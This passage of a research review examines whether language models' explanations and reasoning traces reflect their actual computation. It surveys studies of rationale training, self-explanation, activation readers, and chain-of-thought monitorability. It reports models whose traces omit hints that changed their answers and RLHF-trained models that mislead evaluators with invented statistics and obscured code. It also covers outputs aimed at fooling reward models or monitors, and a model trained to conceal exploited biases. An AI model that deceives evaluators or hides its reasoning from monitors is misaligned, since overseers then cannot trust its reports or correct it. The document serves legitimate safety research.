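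Another stand-in was the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on answers alone. The published formula, 0.8031 × accuracy + 0.6730, can't be right, because it predicts a gain of 107 points for a model that scores 50%. The first term is almost certainly missing a minus sign. With the sign restored, the formula predicts that rationales help on tasks where the answers-only model scores below about 84% and hurt above that. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than five points.

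The losses don't seem to come from poorly written rationales. GPT-4o reviewed 360 rationales and judged all but one helpful for reaching the answer, and a person who checked the exception thought GPT-4o had misjudged it. Using rationales from stronger models, or from prompts written by other people, did not remove the losses. Evidently, a rationale can look sound to a reviewer and still be bad training data for a particular task.

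To test whether the extra text caused the harm regardless of its content, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length on three tasks. Accuracy returned to about the level of the answers-only model, so the harm came from the rationales' content. The result is also relevant to the suggestion that swapped traces helped the maze models by giving them more computation, since filler adds computation too but did not raise accuracy above the answers-only level. However, these three tasks need little reasoning, and mazes may be different.

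The researchers then read 100 cases in which the rationale-trained model was wrong and the answers-only model was right. In 57, the rationale was illogical. For example, the model was given a sentence saying that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late, and had to decide which one. It wrote that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. In 18 cases the rationale missed the point of the question, and in 23 it only repeated the question. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases, whereas Bhambri and colleagues found right answers after wrong traces. The bad reasoning seems to have caused the wrong answers, although a model that had already chosen Hunter might have written the same rationale to fit.

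### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

The long traces that people found tiring to read came from a model whose developers had worked hard on readability. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it. They started with a version called R1-Zero, which they trained without fine-tuning on worked examples. Instead, they rewarded a pretrained model for right answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The researchers think the switching reflects the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages.

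For R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the same pretrained model they had used for R1-Zero on a few thousand readable reasoning traces. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), R1-Zero generated several traces for each problem, and the researchers discarded any with a wrong answer, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style. The researchers then instructed a language model to rewrite more traces in the same style and translate each into the language of the question, and people checked the results.

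The researchers also added a reward for keeping to one language during the next round of reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones, written for an English question, would earn a reward of 0.9. R1's developers trained a much smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The reward kept the traces consistent, while without it they became steadily more mixed as training went on. It left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in programming. The developers did not run this comparison on R1 itself, so the reward's effect on the full-sized model's accuracy is unknown.

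| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After the first round of rewards | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

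The drop on AIME from 77.9% to 59.0% does not show that readable traces reduce accuracy, because R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the lower-scoring model had only been fine-tuned on a few thousand readable traces. That fine-tuning had raised accuracy a great deal from the pretrained model's 15.6%. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small size of the set. The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME but lower on GPQA and on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition. The readable style may have had a lasting negative effect on those two scores, but R1 also went through further fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and another round of reinforcement learning, either of which could be responsible.

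Readability was fairly easy to teach. A few thousand examples and a reward based on a word count were enough to change the language, tone and pronouns of the traces, and R1 uses "I" much more often than R1-Zero did. According to the supplement, the researchers chose this style because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. They also warn that it may lead to "unwarranted trust", because the lively style mostly reflects their own design choices and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence. None of this training checked whether the traces were faithful. A trace entirely in English earns the full language reward even if its steps had nothing to do with the answer.

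R1's traces also aren't always easy to read. R1 may still reason in English when someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese. Participants in the user study found that traces could be tedious to read even when they were in one language and had a friendly tone.

### Human-written and model-written rationales

None of these studies fine-tuned the same model on human-written and model-written rationales for the same questions, so any comparison has to be indirect.

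Explanations are cheaper to get from models than from people. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because paying people to write so many rationales would have been too expensive. DeepSeek's researchers add that people's written answers often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn, which resembles the complaint about missing reasons in the older datasets. They present R1-Zero's success as evidence for this, but it shows only that a model can learn to reason without human examples, not that human examples would have made the model worse. Human explanations do use the terms and level of detail their readers expect, which is the advantage Codella and colleagues wanted.

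Model-written rationales have a quality problem of their own. Researchers usually keep a rationale if the answer after it is right, but a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, or with a rationale that merely restates the question. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, argue that such examples teach a model to go straight from question to answer and treat the rationale as decoration. They gave less weight to examples where the model being trained found either the rationale or the answer hard to predict. If L_r and L_a are the penalties on the two parts, the weight falls as this quantity rises:

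L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|

This is twice the larger of the two penalties, so one bad part is enough to lower an example's weight. With LLaMA-2-7B, the weighting alone raised average accuracy on five sets of questions from 44.3% to 49.4%. One drawback is that a sound but unusual rationale would also lose weight.

DeepSeek's starting examples don't fit either category, since R1-Zero wrote them, people rewrote some, another model imitated the rewriting, and people checked the result. These mixed origins make it hard to say what process a trace describes. A rationale written by a doctor or by GPT-3.5 describes, at best, how its own author reached the answer. R1-Zero was at least trained from the same pretrained model as R1, but the rewriting took its traces further from whatever R1-Zero had computed.

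Xie and colleagues do try to measure faithfulness, by having language models judge whether a rationale supports the trained model's answer. The hospital chatbot would pass that test, because the symptoms it cited do support lymphoma, even though it suggested lymphoma because of the letterhead. A judge who sees only the text can't detect the letterhead's influence, which is a reason to train on explanations that someone has checked against the model's own behaviour.

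Zhu and colleagues came closest to such a check. Using much the same method as Du and colleagues, they cut a rationale off at successive points and counted how many of 100 sampled answers matched the final answer. The share that matched fluctuated for most of the text and then jumped at a single point. They had expected it to climb gradually as the reasoning narrowed the possible answers.

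## Training models to describe their own processing

Researchers can also base the explanations in training data on measurements of the model itself, rather than on what a person or another model would say. For the hospital chatbot, they would delete the letterhead from a referral letter and run the chatbot again. If its suggestion changed, they would write an explanation naming the letterhead and fine-tune the chatbot to give that explanation when a doctor asks.

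### From a measurement to a training example

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built training data this way for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an openly available chat model. The models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, decided how two sentences were logically related, and sorted news into four topics.

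One of their examples is the text "I hate waking up early." The model classifies it as negative, and the researchers record the probability it gives to that answer. They then replace each word in turn with a placeholder and run the model again. The influence of a word w is the resulting fall in probability:

influence(w) = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without w)

Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.95 for the full text, 0.93 without "early" and 0.40 without "hate". The influences are 0.02 and 0.55, so the researchers choose "hate". They write a short conversation in which the model classifies the text as negative, the user asks for the most important word, and the model replies "hate". They then fine-tune the model on thousands of these conversations. Only the last reply counts towards the training loss, so the model gets no direct practice at classifying.

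The researchers also used two other styles of explanation. In one, the model repeats the text with the decisive word blanked out. In the other, it changes a word so that its answer should flip, as in "I love waking up early."

Doi and colleagues call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has the true explanation to copy. They tested the explanations by making the edit each one implied and counting how often the model's answer changed. On 1,000 tweets, removing the word that the 7B model named without training changed its answer 12.4% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the word the researchers had found by measurement.

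Even the measured explanations failed this test about two thirds of the time, probably because many tweets contain several clues and the model can lose any one without changing its answer. Because there are only two possible answers, the most influential word is also the one most likely to flip the answer, so about 34% is close to the best score single-word explanations could get on those tweets.

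The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50,000 constructed examples and added 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples so that they would keep their other abilities. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed the test on new inputs, before and after training.

| Model and style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, name the word | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
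| 7B, blank it out | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| 7B, flip the answer | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| 13B, blank it out | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| 13B, flip the answer | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Fine-tuning on the correct classifications instead usually left scores nearly unchanged or lowered them, so the gains came from the explanations and not from more practice at the tasks.

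Some of the gains in faithfulness may come from less stable answers rather than better explanations. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but after the models were trained to name the decisive word, accuracy on news topics fell from 75% to 53% in the smaller model and from 82% to 60% in the larger one. A model with less stable answers may change them whenever a word is removed, which would raise its faithfulness score. This can't account for the gains on tweets, where the same training raised accuracy. For the other tasks, blanking out random words would show how much this instability contributes to the gains.

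Training a model to name the decisive word slightly improved its ability to do so on new tasks. After training on tweets alone, the 13B model's score rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Training in the other two styles did not reliably carry over to new tasks. Gains carried over more consistently between styles. A model trained only to name the decisive word also got better at blanking it out and at flipping its answer.

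The models might have learned a trick for passing the test, such as always choosing an emotional word. To check for this, Doi and colleagues looked at the words in explanations that passed. The model trained on tweets mostly named words like "hate" and "love" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it hadn't simply memorised a list. But a person would choose these words too. A harder test would use cases like the letterhead, where no reader would expect the decisive detail.

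### Explaining changes inside the network

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained models to give three kinds of explanation.

The first kind of explanation describes a feature, a pattern in the model's activations. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Li and colleagues took their features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many such patterns, and took their training descriptions from a public database.

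The second predicts the effect of swapping activations. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model predicts "France". The researchers copy in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the prediction changes, for example to "Italy". They write the result as a sentence and train on it.

The third predicts the effect of removing part of the input. Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, then deleted it and recorded whether the model's answer changed. This is close to the letterhead case. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time, but without such training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

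In each experiment, the researchers left the target model unchanged and fine-tuned a separate explainer, which could be a copy of the target or a different model. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation, since fine-tuning alters the copy. The next table gives the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right, meaning that the explainer correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

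| Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

A trained copy of the target model performed best, but the training data mattered more than the choice of explainer. Llama, trained to explain a different model, far outperformed untrained Qwen.

For feature descriptions, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the explainers with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the description of the most similar feature in the training data. They report that a self-explainer trained on 0.8% of the training data, or 1,024 features per layer, matched the baseline using all of it.

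The evaluation used four scores out of 100: one for similarity to the reference descriptions, and three for how well a description predicted where a pattern was active. With 0.8% of the data, the self-explainer reached 71%, 80%, 89% and 81% of its final scores, or about 54, 36, 44 and 26. The baseline scored 59, 34, 39 and 19 with all the data. Qwen, trained on the same small sample to explain Llama, reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores. Learning from little data matters in practice because feature descriptions are expensive to produce.

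The self-explainer's descriptions also predicted feature activity slightly better than the reference descriptions it had learned to imitate (45.1 against 43.3). Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the references. Training on thousands of examples presumably averages out scattered errors, but the model would still learn systematic ones.

### Putting another model's activations into words

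Pan and colleagues introduced a related task, LatentQA, in which one model answers questions about another's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes one of the task's training examples. Pan's team instructs the target model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply and copies its activations at the end of that instruction. They then train a second model to use the activations to answer a question about how the assistant writes its responses. The right answer mentions self-assured victory. The researchers get this answer from the instruction, so they don't have to measure anything.

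A language model can write both the instructions and the answers, so these examples are easy to produce. But they cover only things that somebody put into a prompt. Barez and colleagues warn that if the examples are too few or too alike, the second model may memorise superficial links between activations and answers.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested in *Activation Oracles* whether more varied training data would help. They kept Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions and added two kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive, and predicting the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Any unlabeled text can supply examples for the prediction task.

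They then applied the trained models, which they call activation oracles, to models with hidden knowledge. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle that had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when it had trained on all three kinds of task. Adding tasks also added examples, so the researchers ran a comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. One oracle trained on the first two kinds of task, while 60% of the other's examples involved predicting nearby words. The second did better on most measures, even though it saw fewer questions and answers. An oracle trained on a million examples covering all three kinds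 did better still.

The composition of the training data therefore mattered as well as the amount. But the fixed-size comparison added only one task, predicting nearby words, so it is better evidence for the value of that task than for the value of variety in general. The benefit also differed between models. In a test on facts about invented people, the open models' accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with all three kinds of task. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored about 35%, and the choice of training tasks made no clear difference.

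Oracles are often wrong, and their answers don't show when they are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say this is because the oracles were never trained to express uncertainty.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that all such methods can train only on activations whose contents researchers already know. Their own method needs no labelled answers. One model turns an activation h into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both train to reduce the average squared error L between the original and the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

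FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect.

This goal does not require the description to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the first model wrote nonsense, so they began by fine-tuning both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings throughout training. The summaries and a penalty that limited how far the wording could drift kept the descriptions readable.

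The training did not make the model's descriptions accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually got the general theme right even when the details were wrong. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the model might name a king whom the text never mentions.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured anything that affected the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed in about half the trials, so the description had captured at least part of what determined the next line.

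In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

These autoencoders also seem to work on models somewhat different from those they trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found that an autoencoder could describe lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

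### The dispute over privileged access

People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). Li and colleagues propose a version for language models. Under their privileged access hypothesis, a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Their comparisons of Qwen and Llama fit the hypothesis.

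Li and colleagues' results on feature descriptions suggest that an explainer needs to be similar to the target model more than it needs to be the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, scored 77.0 when describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as the 76.2 that Llama-3.1-8B scored on its own features. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format, and 74.1 when the researchers trained that conversion beforehand. They suggest that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's.

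The result of the hint experiment has another possible explanation. The explainer received only text, not activations. A copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer by processing the question in nearly the same way, while Llama has to learn how a different model responds. This gives Qwen an advantage that doesn't require it to examine its own processing.

The best-known negative result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a sentence and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as "lightweight" introspection because the temperature had helped cause the report.

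Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this is like a person learning from a thermometer that she has a fever. She learns about her own body, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues would count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

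Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and did no better than chance.

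Temperature may be an unusually hard test, however. Software applies it after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network has no direct record of the setting. At most, it could detect that the chosen words were ones it had scored as unlikely. Song and colleagues also tested models without special training, and they acknowledge that Binder and colleagues found signs of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' Qwen model also did badly without such training, so models that have privileged access may need the right training data to use it.

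Other evidence for privileged access comes from experiments in which researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that this test requires access to internal states, but question what the models detected. They also tried pushing models towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often reported this as tampering with their activations, which suggests that they could detect something unusual but not identify it as tampering.

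Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. They argue that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense, because a model might use an internal state without representing it as its own. For example, it might predict its behaviour by running through the same computation again.

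Models that describe activations face a similar problem, since they may reconstruct the original text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, the descriptions added nothing a model couldn't learn directly from the text. Barez and colleagues cite a later study by Karvonen's group in which tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a model would behave in altered situations. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

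*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more favourable result. One of its tests uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B either an essay or autoencoder descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the essay, then asked about attributes such as the writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the descriptions led to more accurate answers. Any clue to the native language must be in the essay, so a better reader might find it there, but the autoencoder descriptions revealed information that Qwen had not given when asked about the essay itself.

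## Explanations written by large released models

Most explanations people read come from commercial chatbots. The companies that run them can compare what a chatbot writes about its reasoning with what happened inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

Anthropic's researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. In the first, features that responded to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two calculations produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how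 it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from the training data. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying the 1. It had no such examples to copy for the calculation itself, because training rewarded it only for predicting the right digits. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on journal references. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Text like this can teach a model to add without showing it the steps.

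This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by training a model on different explanations of arithmetic. The researchers also say that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Using the same method, the researchers found a reasoning trace that Claude had built backwards from an answer the user suggested. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Claude can't work out that cosine unaided. The user claimed to have got 4, so Claude worked back from 4 to 0.8 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's trace changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, Claude took the square root of 64, as it said in its trace, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

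### Hints that traces leave out

Tracing a network's internals takes hours even for a short prompt, so researchers usually test released models through their inputs and outputs. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known of these tests, by Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning for correct answers made traces modestly more likely to mention hints, but the improvement then levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints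 for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A reward for the final answer reinforces the use of helpful hints whether or not the trace mentions them.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, including flagships from the winter of 2025–26. The 498 questions came from two standard multiple-choice tests, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Four kinds of hint presented this answer as a Stanford professor's preference, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, the expected answer in the grading software, or an entry from a stolen answer key. A fifth placed it in a hidden tag. These five kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers. A sixth, which only reordered the options, changed too few to be useful.

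Young scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, any trace with telltale words such as "professor believes" passed automatically, and a panel of three models judged the rest. Young also ran a rougher keyword search on the traces and the final answers separately. The table gives the percentages for eight of the models.

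| Model | Claude judge | Keywords, then panel | Keyword in trace | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
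| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

The Claude judge and the keyword method both rank Seed-1.6-Flash last, but many of their other results differ. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. For hints that cite a professor, the Claude judge counted 53.9% of traces as faithful and the keyword method counted 97.3%. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion but then gives other grounds for the same answer would count as faithful under the keyword method but not under the Claude judge.

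How often DeepSeek-R1 discloses hints varies widely with the test. Chen and colleagues found that it did so 39% of the time, Young's two methods give 75% and 95%, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the two studies, so these percentages are a poor way to rank models across studies. Comparisons within one study are more useful. In Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

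Some of the traces that Young counts as unfaithful may also be honest, because an unsure model can switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. At OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, try to correct for this. In their example, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks the one that the hint would name 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses:

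0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

The hint was responsible for 80 of every 85 of those answers, or 94%. But an experimenter who sees only the two rates, 25% and 85%, can be sure of only this share:

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor (a second model that reads the trace) the maximum sensitivity score if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of such answers. Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without, too few runs to estimate these rates for a single question.

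The last two columns of the table matter most to ordinary users, who may see only the final answer. Across the twelve models, keywords appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. That is a strong claim, since the prompt told the models to select one option and a short reply may leave no room for reasons. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a similar gap when researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. The new reasoning traces revealed more than the replies did.

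### Rewards for convincing explanations

In the last stage of training, people's rankings of replies also serve as data. Suppose the hospital asks a doctor to compare two replies from its chatbot, one citing the patient's night sweats and the other citing the letterhead. She will probably prefer the one citing night sweats, because she can't see which detail determined the diagnosis. A reward model, which is trained to predict such choices, will score replies that cite symptoms above those that cite letterheads, and the chatbot will learn to cite symptoms.

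*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgment. The study used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short Python programs.

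The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

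They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question, and students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
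| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. After a model was trained on judgments of arguments, evaluators choosing between two of its answers did worse than chance. The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

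Before the training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers caught easily. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer, using invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test.

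When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding approval or success on weak tests, not from reinforcement learning itself. The study doesn't measure faithfulness, and a convincing argument for a wrong answer might still describe how the model reached it.

These models are old and small, and three minutes is not long to check a passage of that length. Later evidence points the same way but is less complete. An additional experiment by Chua and Evans suggests that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which they offer as a possible reason why the non-reasoning models disclosed so little. Guan and colleagues report that, during training of OpenAI's frontier models, text in a final response occasionally fooled the researchers' monitors and seemed to be there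 to fool a reward model.

Penalties can also remove information from explanations directly. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to exploit a reward model's known biases, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and afterwards it did not disclose them when asked.

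### OpenAI's reports on its reasoning traces

OpenAI's researchers are more interested in whether a trace is useful than in whether it is faithful. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. A trace can omit much of the computation and still reveal the cheating. It can also be faithful but useless to a particular monitor, for instance if the trace is in French and the monitor can't read French. Their score multiplies two rates:

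score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a perfect one would score 1. For tests with hints, the researchers adjust the formula to allow for answers that the hint did not cause.

They tracked this score through the reinforcement learning of two large models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. Chen found a similar early gain and plateau. The score mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. They conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale doesn't meaningfully reduce monitorability, but point out that they studied only two runs.

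Traces were much less informative about flattery. In one test, Scruples, the model reads real anecdotes from an internet forum and judges whether the author behaved badly. The researchers vary whether the user is the author or has already given an opinion. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on this test. Young, using Claude as the judge, also found the least disclosure for hints that cited an earlier answer or a professor.

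Guan and colleagues also rewarded a smaller model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The monitorability score fell sharply, mainly because the traces became very short, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word. In another run, they penalised the model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests. That lowered monitorability in only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in the training tasks. If so, a reward's effect on explanations depends on the composition of the training data.

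OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid putting such pressure on the trace. It rewards the outcome and avoids penalising bad reasoning, so that training doesn't encourage the model to leave anything out. Guan and colleagues say that "others" do the same, though DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language. Guan and colleagues also warn that pressure on final answers can affect traces.

The policy has not always been followed. In an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI says that automated graders accidentally scored a limited number of reasoning traces while some released models were being trained. OpenAI says it fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment written after discussions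 with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees with that analysis.

OpenAI has since published monitorability results for models from o3 to GPT-5.4 and released many of the tests. In September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models in the model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone can't explain the drop.

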